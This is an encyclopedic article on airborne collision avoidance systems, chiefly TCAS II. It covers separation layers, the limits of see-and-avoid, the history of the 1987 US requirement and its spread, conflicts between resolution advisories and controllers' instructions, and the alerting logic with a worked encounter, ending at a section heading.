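# Airborne collision avoidance systems and conflicts between their advice and controllers' instructions

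## How aircraft are kept apart and where collision avoidance systems fit

An airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS, the international name for all such systems) tracks the traffic around an aircraft and alerts the pilots when another aircraft comes dangerously close. More capable versions also give the pilots a manoeuvre to avoid it. Most airliners carry TCAS II, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System. The European Union (2025) requires TCAS II or its newer successor on turbine-powered aeroplanes that weigh more than 5,700 kilograms at take-off or may carry more than 19 passengers. The equipment works without help from the ground, but air traffic controllers direct the same aircraft by radio, and their instructions occasionally contradict the system's advice.

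The cockpit system is a late addition to a larger set of safeguards against collisions. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, divides these safeguards into three layers. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025), a handbook from Europe's air traffic management organisation, lists the safeguards in each. The first layer is airspace design and limits on traffic. In the second, controllers keep aircraft a set distance apart. The third, collision avoidance, is for cases in which the first two have failed. It relies on a computer alarm on the controller's screen, the equipment in the cockpit, and the pilot's own eyes.

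### Routes, separation and clearances

The first layer of separation is planned before any two aircraft meet. Designers lay out routes and airspace so that streams of traffic stay apart horizontally or vertically, and traffic managers limit the number of flights so that controllers can cope. The number of pairs of aircraft that could collide grows faster than the number of aircraft. *Limitations of the See-and-Avoid Principle* (Hobbs, 1991), an Australian research report, gives the number of pairs among N aircraft in one piece of airspace as N × (N − 1) / 2. Five aircraft make ten pairs, and ten aircraft make forty-five.

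Some conflicts remain, and controllers resolve them one by one. They apply a separation standard, which is the minimum distance that two aircraft must keep between them, either horizontally or vertically. One aircraft may therefore pass directly over another if the height difference is large enough. The minimums vary with the airspace and the aircraft. At cruising heights, the vertical minimum is usually 1,000 feet. At Reagan National Airport in Washington, the radar standard between an airliner and a helicopter flying by visual rules is 1.5 miles horizontally or 500 feet vertically, according to *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on a collision there in January 2025.

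Vertical separation works only if everyone measures height in the same way. An altimeter is a pressure gauge, and air pressure changes with the weather as well as with height. At cruising heights, crews therefore set their altimeters to one standard sea-level pressure, 29.92 inches of mercury, whatever the weather. They give their height as a flight level, which is the reading in hundreds of feet, so 36,000 feet is flight level 360, or FL 360. The reading may differ from the true height, but the error is nearly the same for neighbouring aircraft, so the gap between them is about right.

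Controllers keep aircraft apart by issuing clearances. A clearance authorises a crew to proceed on stated terms, for example to climb to FL 360 or fly a certain heading. The pilot reads it back and must keep to it until the controller changes it, except in an emergency. Separation depends on this compliance, because a controller who sends a second aircraft through FL 350 is relying on the first to stay at FL 360.

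Not every flight gets this service in full. Airliners fly under instrument flight rules, and in controlled airspace the controller separates them from each other. Many light aircraft and helicopters fly under visual flight rules, which rely much more on pilots to watch for other aircraft. A controller can also make a pilot who reports the other aircraft in sight responsible for separation, by telling that pilot to maintain visual separation. The NTSB pointed out that US rules then set no minimum distance between the aircraft.

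A controller has an overhead view of the traffic, the flight plans and a record of every clearance, but can act only by speaking, usually to one crew at a time, and the radar picture may be a few seconds old. The radar data used in simulations of the Washington collision was updated once every 4.7 seconds. A crew always knows its own aircraft's height, speed and rate of climb and can change them at once, but it knows much less about where other aircraft are going.

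### Radar, transponders and ADS-B

The simplest radar detects echoes, which show an aircraft's position but not its identity or height. Controllers rely on the aircraft's transponder for those. This is a radio that replies when a ground station interrogates it. A Mode A transponder replies with a four-digit code, which the controller usually assigns. Mode C adds the pressure altitude, which is the height measured on the standard pressure setting. Mode S adds an address unique to the aircraft, can transmit data such as airspeed and heading, and provides a data link between aircraft.

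TCAS II uses the same equipment. It interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft, works out their range from the time the replies take, reads their altitude from the replies and estimates their direction with a directional antenna. It can calculate an escape manoeuvre if the other aircraft's transponder reports altitude, even if that aircraft has no TCAS. If both aircraft have TCAS II, the two units use the Mode S link to coordinate opposite manoeuvres, one up and one down. TCAS II cannot detect an aircraft that has no transponder or has its transponder switched off.

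An aircraft with ADS-B (Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast) Out obtains its position from satellites and broadcasts it at least once a second, along with its altitude, ground speed and other data, without being interrogated. ADS-B In receives these broadcasts and, with a suitable display, shows pilots the aircraft around them. It also shows which way each is heading, which the TCAS II standard does not require. Some ADS-B In equipment gives spoken traffic alerts, but none of it recommends an escape manoeuvre. The United States has required ADS-B Out in most controlled airspace since January 2020, but it still had no such requirement for ADS-B In when the NTSB published its report in January 2026.

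### An alarm for the controller and an alarm for the crew

Short-term conflict alert (STCA) software uses the controller's radar data to project aircraft tracks forward, typically by up to two minutes. It raises an alarm when two aircraft have lost separation or are about to. Projecting further ahead would mainly produce more false alarms, because the predicted tracks would be too inaccurate.

The American version runs three calculations at once, for aircraft on straight paths, for aircraft that are manoeuvring and for aircraft that are simply close together. All three trigger the same tone and flashing "CA" beside both aircraft, so the controller has to work out how serious the conflict is. Staff at the Washington tower told the NTSB that the alarms were "pretty common" and often concerned aircraft whose paths were already diverging. The alarm also does not include a remedy. The controller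 has to notice it, judge it, choose an instruction and give it over the radio.

TCAS II gives two grades of alert directly to the pilots. A traffic advisory (TA) warns that another aircraft may become a threat. A voice calls "Traffic, traffic", and the other aircraft's symbol on the cockpit display turns into a yellow disc. The crew should look for the aircraft and get ready, but should not manoeuvre. A resolution advisory (RA) is an instruction to climb, descend, level off or keep a vertical rate. The voice calls, for instance, "Climb, climb", and coloured bands on the vertical speed indicator mark the rates to avoid in red and the rates to fly in green. TCAS II never advises a turn. Although an RA is called an advisory, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) expects crews to comply with it immediately. Both grades of alert normally come less than a minute before the aircraft would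 be closest.

The ban on manoeuvring after a TA has to do with the limits of the display, because a pilot who turns away from a symbol may be turning towards the aircraft. EUROCONTROL warns that a symbol's bearing can be wrong by as much as 30 degrees. The symbol's movement across the screen also doesn't show the other aircraft's track, because the aircraft carrying the display is moving too. Nor does the display show what the controller has told the other crew.

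No mechanism prevents the airborne alarm from sounding before the controller and the ground alarm have failed, although the FAA's *ACAS* (2022) presents the safety nets as a cascade in that order. TCAS works from its own measurements, so an RA can sound while a controller is still reacting to the conflict alert, or before the controller has noticed anything. If the controller responds to the alert with a turn, the instruction will not contradict the RA, which is always vertical. But one of the model phrases for American controllers is "advise you turn left and climb immediately", and the RA may forbid a climb.

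### How far eyesight can be trusted

See-and-avoid, the pilot's duty to spot other aircraft by eye and keep clear of them, is the oldest safeguard against collisions. US regulations require it whenever the weather permits, under both instrument and visual flight rules, even when the cockpit has traffic equipment.

In May 1988 a Cessna 172 and a Piper Tomahawk collided in good visibility near Coolangatta, Queensland, killing four people. Australia's Bureau of Air Safety Investigation promised to examine whether the see-and-avoid principle, which relies on pilots to spot other aircraft and steer clear of them, was practicable. In the resulting report, Hobbs reviewed the research on what a pilot has to do and found weaknesses in every step.

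Pilots can spot other aircraft only while they are looking outside. Private pilots in an American study did so about half the time, and a rough estimate from the late 1960s was that airline pilots did so about a fifth of the time. Searching is slow because people see sharply only at the centre of their vision. Five degrees away, daylight acuity falls to a quarter of its central value. A pilot would need about 54 glances of about a second each to cover a view 180 degrees wide and 30 degrees high, and the scene would have changed by the end. An aircraft on a collision course is also hard to notice. If both aircraft are flying straight at constant speeds, each grows larger in the other's windscreen but stays in the same place, and people notice moving objects much more easily.

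Sighting the aircraft is only the start. Hobbs took from an FAA circular a breakdown, based on military data, of the time that follows:

| Step | Seconds |
|---|---|
| See the object | 0.1 |
| Recognise it as an aircraft | 1.0 |
| Recognise the collision course | 5.0 |
| Decide what to do | 4.0 |
| Move the controls | 0.4 |
| Aircraft responds | 2.0 |
| Total | 12.5 |

The time spent searching comes on top of this, and older or less experienced pilots probably need longer.

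An approaching aircraft can still look too small to identify 12.5 seconds before impact. In one of the report's examples, a light aircraft and a military jet close at 600 knots, and the oncoming aircraft spans half a degree three seconds before impact. Apparent size is inversely proportional to the time remaining, so at 12.5 seconds the aircraft spans only about 0.12 degrees, or seven minutes of arc. After a collision near Salt Lake City, American investigators suggested that a pilot could identify an aircraft only once it spanned at least twelve minutes of arc. In this example the oncoming aircraft reaches that size 7.5 seconds before impact, five seconds too late. Hobbs acknowledged that this is a harsh case, since only about a quarter of encounters are head-on and many involve slower aircraft. He cites a 1970 estimate by Graham and Orr that see-and-avoid prevents 97 per cent of possible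 collisions at closing speeds between 101 and 199 knots, but only 47 per cent above 400 knots.

More direct evidence comes from flight trials that John Andrews ran in the United States. Twenty-four pilots each flew a Beech Bonanza across country. They believed the study was about workload and were told to call out any traffic they saw. They did not know that a Cessna 421 would intercept them several times on a near-collision course. Although they were in cruise with little to do, they sighted it in only 36 of 64 encounters (56 per cent).

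Andrews also found that a traffic alert made the pilot's search about eight times as effective, because the pilot then knew where to look. Sightings cannot rise eightfold when pilots already see more than half of the intruders unaided. But without an alert, the chance of a sighting generally stays low until shortly before impact, so the case for the TA is that it probably helps pilots see the intruder earlier, which gives them badly needed time.

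Aircraft may still collide even when their pilots see each other in time to react. Two aircraft that meet head-on with wings level present a small target to each other. If both pilots bank at the last moment and the wings end up at right angles, the target grows and a collision becomes more likely.

Hobbs concluded that see-and-avoid without alerts has a limited place as a last resort at low closing speeds, but is "completely unsuitable as a primary traffic separation method for scheduled services". Australia's aviation regulator accepted much of this but thought the criticism had gone too far. In its replies of 1998 and 2001, it argued that people had come to undervalue lookout, that pilots who rely on radio calls may scan less, and that full air traffic control wherever airlines fly would cost more than the risk justified. That argument is reasonable for quiet airspace and slow aircraft,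 though see-and-avoid can fail even at low speeds. After two air tour aeroplanes collided in Alaska in 2019, the NTSB counted the "inherent limitations" of see-and-avoid among the probable causes, as Werfelman (2021) reported in *Unseen*. For jets closing at more than 400 knots, Graham and Orr estimated that see-and-avoid works about half the time.

### When the cockpit and the controller disagree

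For an airliner, the RA is often the last safeguard with a good chance of working, and it can arrive at the same time as a controller's instruction. Suppose a controller notices late that two aircraft will meet at FL 360 and tells one crew to descend. Seconds later that crew hears "Climb, climb", because the two TCAS units have coordinated a descent for the other aircraft. The controller can see the wider traffic but may not know about the RA until a pilot reports it. TCAS re-evaluates the encounter every second but does not take the controller's instructions into account. If the first crew obeys the controller and the other crew obeys TCAS, both aircraft descend. This happened over Überlingen, Germany, in July 2002, when two aircraft collided and 71 people died.

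The designers of TCAS expected crews to follow the RA without asking for a clearance and to tell the controller once they had time, according to the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, a study of that accident. Airlines now put this in their manuals. PSA Airlines, whose aircraft was in the Washington collision, tells its pilots to follow an RA even against a controller's instructions, unless doing so would compromise the safety of the flight. The rule helps only if pilots follow it in the few seconds they have and the advice is sound. Whom should a crew obey when the cockpit system and the controller disagree, and how well does the answer work?

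## From the first research to the 1987 American requirement

Work on a cockpit alarm began when few American controllers had radar. In 1955 only two of the country's 20 en-route control centres used it, and most airline and military aircraft flew under visual flight rules, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Safer Skies with TCAS* (1989), a study for Congress. On 30 June 1956 a Trans World Airlines Super Constellation and a United Air Lines DC-7 collided over the Grand Canyon in Arizona, and all 128 people aboard died. Both aircraft were in uncontrolled airspace, where crews had to watch for and avoid other aircraft themselves. The airlines responded with their first concerted effort to develop a collision avoidance system.

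Congress did not require collision avoidance systems until 1987. Much of the delay occurred because early systems could detect only aircraft that carried the same new equipment. Engineers did not show until 1980 that ordinary transponders could be used instead.

### Systems that every aircraft had to carry

J. S. Morrel, an engineer at Bendix Radio in Baltimore, judged danger by the time left before two aircraft would meet, roughly their distance divided by their closing speed. TCAS still uses this idea. Two aircraft one nautical mile apart have 36 seconds left at a closing speed of 100 knots, but only six at 600 knots, so no fixed distance would suit both. In *Physical Aspects of Collision Avoidance*, Morrel (1957) argued that aviation needed complementary ground control and airborne systems. He thought that a device that only warned of nearby aircraft would not make flying safe enough,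 and that a proper system also had to assess the risk and show the pilot a manoeuvre that would work.

In *Visual Avoidance in the Air*, a contribution to a navigation journal's forum, Hentschel pointed out that most collisions happened near airports, in full daylight and clear weather. Another contributor wanted airborne devices to be "a final safety factor to provide against human error", not a form of traffic control.

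The FAA gave Bendix a contract for a collision avoidance system in 1958, according to *Time and Frequency Relating to Collision Avoidance System* (1971), and other companies later built their own. In one family of designs, every aircraft carried a precise clock, synchronised with all the others, and transmitted in its own time slot. Because the time of each transmission was fixed, a receiver could calculate the distance to the sender from the signal's delay and the closing speed from its shift in frequency.

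Jerry Welch led the TCAS programme at Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *Looking Back* (2008), he recalled that the airlines' prototypes worked. But they were impractical, because every existing aircraft would have needed expensive equipment before the system could detect it.

In 1971 a DC-9 airliner and a Marine Corps jet collided in California, killing 50 people. That year, after congressional hearings on collisions, the FAA began to develop and test collision avoidance technology itself. By 1975 it had evaluated three systems and concluded that they gave good protection in some airspace but had severe limitations in dense traffic. All three needed dedicated equipment on every aircraft.

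Ground control was improving meanwhile. The FAA set up Terminal Control Areas around major airports, which pilots needed a clearance to enter, and gave controllers conflict alert software. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that no two airliners under positive control had collided in the United States since 1965. The greater danger to an airliner was a light aircraft that the controller was not separating from it. Yet the owners of light aircraft had the least reason to buy special equipment. Harman (1989) explained in *TCAS*, a Lincoln Laboratory account of the system, that a special transponder would have made a small aircraft visible to airliners without giving its own pilot any warning.

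### Making ordinary transponders work

Many light aircraft already had a transponder for air traffic control. The beacon-based collision avoidance system (BCAS), first demonstrated in 1974, interrogated these transponders from the air, so the first airline to install it would have been protected immediately against every aircraft with a working transponder. For the same reason, the developers of its successor, TCAS, required that it work with existing, unmodified transponders.

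The rule made the engineering much harder. Engineers had designed transponder signals for ground radar just after the Second World War. When the signals travelled between two aircraft, they also bounced off the ground or sea, and the echoes garbled the message. Some experts told Harman and his colleagues that this alone would make the concept impractical. To test this, the laboratory flew two aircraft on slowly diverging paths over ocean, cities, desert and frozen lakes. One transmitted half-microsecond pulses, and the other recorded each pulse and its echoes. The laboratory found echoes everywhere. Over a calm sea near Cape Cod, with the antennas under both aircraft, the echo could be stronger than the direct signal. TCAS therefore relies mainly on an antenna on top of the fuselage. Its receiver also becomes less sensitive for about 20 microseconds after a strong pulse, so it ignores most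 echoes.

Overlapping replies were another problem, because one interrogation could trigger every older transponder in range. Engineers at the MITRE Corporation, an FAA contractor, proposed interrogating in steps of increasing power. A weak signal draws replies only from the transponders that receive it best. A suppression signal then silences those, and a stronger interrogation reaches the next group, so fewer replies overlap at each step.

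During this work, a collision over San Diego made the problem more urgent. On 25 September 1978, a Pacific Southwest Airlines Boeing 727 approaching to land struck a Cessna 172, killing 144 people, seven of them on the ground. The airliner's crew had accepted responsibility for visual separation from the Cessna, then lost sight of it. The NTSB's finding on the cause centred on the crew's failure to tell the controller that they had lost sight of the Cessna. It also criticised procedures that let controllers rely on visual separation by pilots when they could have used radar separation.

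Nine months later, in June 1979, the FAA indicated to Congress that surveillance through transponders was not technically feasible. Its flight trials of the stepped-power method had failed. According to Welch, they failed because the attenuator, which set the power of each interrogation, was unstable, slow and too coarse. In 1980 his colleague Joe DiBartolo and a commercial supplier built a steadier one, and the laboratory flew it in a Cessna 421. Welch took part in the work, and his short account may make the solution sound neater than it was. The Office of Technology Assessment attributed BCAS's problems to radio interference in busy airspace, which only costly ground equipment could cure. In both accounts, dense traffic was the obstacle.

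The FAA had also considered putting the collision avoidance computer on the ground. *Air Traffic Control Development at Lincoln Laboratory* (Drouilhet, 1989) describes Intermittent Positive Control, a concept in which ground stations would track uncontrolled aircraft and send them avoidance commands through a new data link that became Mode S.

In June 1981 the FAA's administrator, J. Lynn Helms, chose an improved airborne version of BCAS and called it the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). It had to work in dense traffic and without ground equipment, and be compatible with the existing control system. The FAA planned three versions. TCAS I would give only TAs, TCAS II would add vertical RAs, and TCAS III would add advice to turn. Advising turns required much better bearing measurements, because an error could make an aircraft passing on the left appear to be passing on the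 right, and the system might then direct the pilot towards it.

### Cerritos and the Act of Congress

The NTSB had been asking for such a system for years, but it can only recommend safety measures. Between 1967 and 1987 it sent the FAA 116 recommendations on preventing midair collisions, eleven of which called for airborne equipment that would warn pilots and guide them in avoiding a collision. In 1969 it asked for low-cost systems for all civil aircraft. In 1971 it asked for a system for airliners and larger private aircraft, and for funding for ground equipment to support it. In 1972 it asked for a combined programme of training, procedures, control equipment and collision avoidance systems.

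On 31 August 1986 an Aeromexico DC-9 approaching Los Angeles from Tijuana collided with a single-engined Piper at about 6,500 feet over Cerritos, California. All 64 people on the airliner and three on the Piper died, along with 15 on the ground. The Piper's pilot had entered the Terminal Control Area without a clearance. His transponder did not report altitude, so the conflict alert software could not include his aircraft, and the controller did not notice its symbol.

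Three more midair collisions killed 20 people between January and May 1987. All four collisions happened in daylight and good visibility, and each time at least one aircraft was in contact with a radar controller who was unaware of the conflict. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1987), a letter to the FAA, concluded that a system that depended on perfect human performance and had no automated backup was not safe enough. The board wanted independent alarms in the air and on the ground. It believed TCAS on the DC-9 would have prevented the Cerritos collision, but only if the Piper had also had an altitude-reporting transponder, which TCAS needs to give an RA.

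The FAA proposed a TCAS requirement in August 1987. Congress then made it law in the Airport and Airway Safety and Capacity Expansion Act, enacted on 30 December. The Act gave the FAA 18 months to certify TCAS II and operators another 30 months, until 30 December 1991, to install it on every aircraft with more than 30 passenger seats, including foreign aircraft in American airspace.

Congress also told the FAA to require altitude-reporting transponders more widely, to address the gap that Cerritos had exposed. Harman cites a 1983 estimate that the other aircraft would have a transponder in 92 per cent of an airliner's close encounters, but would report altitude in only 61 per cent. In June 1988 the FAA made altitude reporting compulsory above 10,000 feet and within 30 miles of a Terminal Control Area, among other places.

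The FAA issued the final TCAS rule in January 1989. About half of the 70 comments on the proposal raised concerns about the timetable, but the statute did not allow the FAA to change it for large aircraft. The agency relaxed the rule for aircraft with 20 to 30 seats, which could carry TCAS I and had six years to comply instead of five.

### Whether the airlines could meet the deadline

A TCAS II unit cost about $70,000 before installation. Fitting one would take 500 to 1,000 hours of labour and keep the aircraft on the ground for about five days. Airlines normally did such heavy work on each aircraft every four years, but they would have only about two years to install the units, so they would have to take roughly half the fleet out of scheduled service. The industry would also need to hire about 1,000 more technicians, or use overtime and cut other maintenance. During the same period, airlines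 had to install windshear warnings and repair ageing aircraft. Foreign airlines objected that the United States should have waited for ICAO to agree on international standards.

The Office of Technology Assessment took these objections seriously, but it also worried that nobody knew how pilots, controllers and hundreds of TCAS II units would affect one another, since no more than two airliners with the system had ever flown at the same time. Airlines had good reason to delay buying the equipment until 1991, in case the design changed. At worst, they might then equip the whole fleet within months and discover a fault that affected every aircraft. But simply extending the deadline would only have postponed the benefits. The office therefore recommended equipping 15 to 30 per cent of the fleet by the end of 1990, studying the results, and finishing in 1992 or 1993.

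Congress allowed more time, and in April 1990 the FAA adopted a phased schedule that ended on 30 December 1993. By March 1993 more than 3,500 aeroplanes, about 65 per cent of the airline fleet, had TCAS II.

### The requirement spreads

According to the Flight Safety Foundation, an independent safety organisation, a European air traffic control programme adopted a policy in 1995 of making collision avoidance systems compulsory. The 1996 collision near Charkhi Dadri, India, strengthened the case for a worldwide standard, which ICAO then introduced. Both the European policy and the ICAO standard applied first to large aircraft and later to smaller ones.

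| Requirement for TCAS II or equivalent | Deadline | Aircraft covered |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1987 Act | End of 1991, later 1993 | More than 30 passenger seats |
| Europe, first phase | January 2000 | Turbine aeroplanes over 15,000 kg or with more than 30 passenger seats |
| ICAO, first phase | January 2003 | Same as Europe's first phase |
| Europe and ICAO, second phase | January 2005 | Turbine aeroplanes over 5,700 kg or with more than 19 passenger seats |

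The original American rule was based on the number of seats, so it left out cargo aircraft, although a collision with one is just as dangerous. The main US rule for airlines is now based on weight and requires TCAS II on turbine-powered aeroplanes above 33,000 pounds (about 15,000 kilograms). Some smaller airliners therefore need TCAS II in Europe but may fly with TCAS I in the United States.

### False alarms and the controllers' objections

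Unnecessary alerts were a concern from the first trials. Piedmont Airlines flew early equipment on two Boeing 727s in 1981 and 1982, with the displays hidden from the pilots. In a second trial, in 1987, pilots could use the information in clear weather. They liked the help in finding traffic, but the system gave alerts more often than expected. United Airlines then flew a fuller version on two aircraft in 1988, and its pilots "felt naked" without the system when the trial ended. United found that TCAS II would substantially improve safety if engineers changed the logic to remove disruptive and unnecessary advisories.

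Engineers revised the software repeatedly. *TCAS Development and the Federal Role*, the first part of the Office of Technology Assessment's study, describes a flaw in the version United tested. If the other aircraft changed course after an RA, TCAS could declare its advice invalid and leave the crew without guidance. The next version could calculate a new manoeuvre instead.

Problems persisted in airline service. Some units gave advisories about aircraft that did not exist, until engineers corrected the software. Others gave alerts when an aircraft was climbing towards a level safely below another, because TCAS had no information about the controller's instruction to level off there. Supporters pointed to the ground proximity warning system, which warns pilots that they are about to fly into terrain. Pilots had also lost confidence in that system because of false alarms after the FAA required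 it in 1974, yet crashes into terrain fell sharply.

Controllers complained instead that crews following RAs disrupted the traffic they were trying to separate. In its *Safety Recommendation* (1993), the NTSB judged some of their concerns well founded but thought that many arose because the FAA had not trained controllers adequately before installation began. In one incident in July 1991, an American Airlines DC-10 over Ontario was 1,000 feet above a United Boeing 737, as the controller intended. TCAS apparently told the DC-10's crew only to monitor their vertical speed, but the captain thought he heard "Descend" and went down 700 feet. The aircraft passed two miles apart horizontally and 300 feet apart vertically.

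A more serious incident occurred near Detroit on 29 March 1992. Two Northwest Airlines aircraft, a DC-9 and a Boeing 757, both with TCAS, were converging at 10,000 feet when the controller told the 757 to climb. The 757's TCAS then issued an advisory to descend. The captain knew that the controller had seen the other aircraft, assumed that the controller's instruction therefore had priority, and kept climbing. The DC-9 was also climbing, because its crew were following TCAS. The two aircraft came within 0.3 miles of each other in cloud. The NTSB concluded that they would have been farther apart if neither had carried TCAS.

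The board asked for annual training for radar controllers and simulator practice for pilots. Most airlines were then teaching TCAS with lectures, videos, computer lessons and written tests, so a pilot's first RA could come in flight. The FAA's training guidance mentioned simulators, but airlines did not have to follow it.

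## How TCAS II decides what to tell the pilots

About once a second, TCAS II estimates how soon its own aircraft could meet each aircraft it tracks, and it gives an alert if that time is too short. For an RA, it also works out a direction and a vertical speed. An FAA booklet explains the steps for version 7.1, the latest version of the software, whose standard dates from June 2008.

### Finding and tracking other aircraft

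A Mode S transponder broadcasts its aircraft's address once a second. TCAS picks up this signal and interrogates that aircraft alone, every five seconds while it is far away and every second once it nears the range for a traffic advisory (TA). Older Mode C transponders have no address, so TCAS must interrogate them together. Each reply lasts 20.3 microseconds, long enough for the replies of two aircraft to garble each other if their distances from the TCAS aircraft differ by less than 1.7 nautical miles. The receiver can separate up to three overlapping replies. To limit how many overlap, TCAS uses the stepped-power method that MITRE's engineers proposed, with 24 steps in the forward direction.

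TCAS calculates closing speed from successive measurements of the distance to the other aircraft. That aircraft reports its altitude in steps of 25 or 100 feet, depending on its equipment, and TCAS estimates its vertical speed from the time it takes to cross these steps. An aircraft climbing at 1,500 feet a minute takes four seconds to cross a 100-foot step but only one second to cross a 25-foot step, so TCAS can detect a change in its climb sooner with the smaller steps.

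TCAS has to track aircraft reliably out to 14 nautical miles, but it shares its frequencies with ground radar, and too many interrogations would keep transponders from answering the radar. Each unit therefore counts the other TCAS aircraft within about 30 nautical miles and reduces its own transmissions as the number grows, so that TCAS never blocks a transponder for more than 2 per cent of the time.

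### Time to closest approach

The first test is whether the two aircraft could soon be close in distance. The basic measure is Morrel's estimate of the time to closest approach, now called tau:

τ = −r / ṙ

Here r is the straight-line distance between the aircraft, and ṙ is its rate of change, which is negative when the aircraft are getting closer.

Plain tau fails when aircraft close slowly, for example when one overtakes another on almost the same track. At a closing speed of 20 knots, tau does not fall to 35 seconds, the RA threshold at cruising heights, until the aircraft are about 1,200 feet apart. A slight turn by either pilot could then bring them together in much less than 35 seconds.

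TCAS therefore uses a modified tau, which includes a minimum distance called DMOD:

τ(mod) = −(r² − DMOD²) / (r × ṙ)

If r is smaller than DMOD, TCAS sets modified tau to zero. At cruising heights, DMOD for an RA is 1.1 nautical miles. With modified tau, the slow overtaking aircraft reaches the RA threshold at 1.2 nautical miles instead of 0.2. For aircraft closing at 900 knots, the threshold moves only from 8.75 to 8.9 nautical miles.

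The modified formula allows for the other aircraft accelerating towards one's own at a sustained third of g, the acceleration due to gravity. But it only approximates the time this would leave. Kuchar (2006), in *Evaluation of Proposed Changes to the ACAS Modified Tau Calculation*, reported that the estimate could be more than 20 seconds too short in some slow encounters. TCAS also uses modified tau to predict the vertical gap between the aircraft, so the error can lead to an RA in the wrong direction. In one simulated encounter, TCAS advised a descent, and both aircraft descended and came dangerously close. With an exact formula, TCAS advised a climb through the other aircraft's altitude, which kept them apart.

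Kuchar compared the formulas in five altitude bands, running 200,000 encounters per band for each combination of formula, equipment and pilot response. When the other aircraft had no TCAS, the exact formula greatly reduced the risk in the highest band, where the model contained many slow encounters, but slightly increased the overall risk. It also produced about 10 per cent more RAs that took one aircraft through the other's altitude. Kuchar concluded that the results did not justify a change. The weakness was real, but nobody had identified a case of it in actual operations.

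### Height, and the thresholds for an alert

If the aircraft could soon be close in distance, TCAS checks their heights. It counts them as close in height if the vertical gap is already below a limit called ZTHR, or if they are on course to reach the same altitude within a set time. TCAS calculates the time until they reach the same altitude, called the vertical tau, by dividing the height difference by the vertical closing speed. It gives an alert only if the aircraft meet both the distance and height criteria.

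Longer warning times give more protection but also more unnecessary alerts. The thresholds therefore depend on altitude, as the FAA's figures show:

| Own altitude (feet) | Tau, TA / RA (seconds) | DMOD, TA / RA (nautical miles) | ZTHR, TA / RA (feet) | Vertical miss sought, ALIM (feet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1,000 above ground | 20 / no RA | 0.30 / no RA | 850 / no RA | no RA |
| 1,000–2,350 above ground | 25 / 15 | 0.33 / 0.20 | 850 / 600 | 300 |
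| 2,350–5,000 | 30 / 20 | 0.48 / 0.35 | 850 / 600 | 300 |
| 5,000–10,000 | 40 / 25 | 0.75 / 0.55 | 850 / 600 | 350 |
| 10,000–20,000 | 45 / 30 | 1.00 / 0.80 | 850 / 600 | 400 |
| 20,000–42,000 | 48 / 35 | 1.30 / 1.10 | 850 / 700 | 600 |
| Above 42,000 | 48 / 35 | 1.30 / 1.10 | 1,200 / 800 | 700 |

The TA has wider limits than the RA, so it usually comes first, by 10 to 15 seconds. A sudden manoeuvre by the other aircraft can shorten this interval.

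TCAS may withhold an RA even when another aircraft is inside the limits. It estimates how far to the side the other aircraft will pass, and gives no RA if a reliable estimate is larger than DMOD. It stops using the estimate if either aircraft manoeuvres. TCAS also withholds an RA if it is very uncertain about the other aircraft's track, according to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), which describes the logic as a collection of heuristic rules.

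### Choosing a direction and a strength

TCAS projects the other aircraft's path to the closest approach, assuming it keeps its present speed and direction. It then projects two paths for its own aircraft, one for a climb and one for a descent. Both assume a standard pilot response, in which the pilot takes five seconds to react and then accelerates the aircraft vertically at a quarter of g until it is climbing or descending at 1,500 feet a minute.

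TCAS normally picks the direction that leaves the larger vertical gap. But if one direction avoids crossing the other aircraft's altitude and leaves at least ALIM, the distance in the last column of the table, TCAS chooses it even when crossing would leave a larger gap. Some installations block climb advisories at high altitude, or when the flaps and landing gear are in certain positions, because the aircraft could not climb fast enough.

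TCAS then looks for the advisory that changes the present flight path least while still providing ALIM. If the aircraft is level and only needs to stay out of the airspace below, the advisory may just forbid a descent. If it is climbing towards the other aircraft, levelling off may be enough. TCAS calls for a climb or descent only when such limits would not provide ALIM.

Pilots' behaviour led to two changes in these rules. Earlier versions often told a descending crew to climb, or a climbing crew to descend, and pilots did not follow most of these advisories. Since version 7.0, if one TCAS aircraft is climbing towards another that is descending, and they are still well separated in altitude, TCAS first tells both crews to limit their vertical speed. The pilots probably intend to level off anyway, and TCAS can strengthen the advice if they don't. Some pilots responded to the call "Adjust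 vertical speed, adjust" by climbing or descending faster, when the correct response was always to reduce vertical speed. Version 7.1 replaced this call with "Level off, level off". The new advisory often calls for a larger reduction in vertical speed than is needed to avoid the other aircraft, but it is harder to misread.

### Coordinating two aircraft

When both aircraft have TCAS II, the first unit to identify a threat chooses an upward or downward direction for its advisory and sends the other unit a message limiting it to the opposite direction. The second unit still sets the strength of its own advisory. Both units repeat their messages every second until the RA ends.

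Sometimes both units identify the threat at the same moment and choose the same direction. The unit with the higher Mode S address then detects the clash and switches to the opposite direction.

### A worked encounter at cruising height

Suppose that a mistake has put two airliners on a head-on course at FL 360. Their altimeters differ slightly, so aircraft A is 100 feet above aircraft B. Each is flying at 450 knots, which gives a closing speed of 900 knots, or a quarter of a nautical mile a second. The thresholds for this altitude produce the following sequence in aircraft A, to the nearest tenth of a second:

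| Seconds to closest approach | Distance (nautical miles) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 48.6 | 12.1 | Modified tau reaches 48 seconds: "Traffic, traffic" |
| 35.5 | 8.9 | Modified tau reaches 35 seconds: "Climb, climb" |
| 30.5 | 7.6 | The pilots begin to climb |
| 27.4 | 6.9 | The climb reaches 1,500 feet a minute |
| 0 | 0 | The aircraft pass |

Aircraft A gains about 39 feet while it accelerates, then climbs at 25 feet a second for the remaining 27.4 seconds, for a total gain of about 725 feet. With the initial 100 feet, it would pass 825 feet above B if B stayed level. A descent would take it through B's altitude and leave 625 feet between them. Staying level would leave 100 feet, short of the required 600, so TCAS advises a climb.

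If B also has TCAS and its crew respond in the same way, B descends as A climbs. The vertical gap reaches 600 feet about 19 seconds before they pass. Both crews then hear "Level off, level off", which limits how far the aircraft stray from their assigned levels. They pass somewhat more than 600 feet apart, because each aircraft keeps climbing or descending while its pilots react.

The calculation depends heavily on a prompt response. Each second of delay reduces the separation by 25 feet. If only A manoeuvres and its pilots take 15 seconds to respond instead of five, the aircraft pass 575 feet apart, less than TCAS's target.

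### Changing and ending the advice

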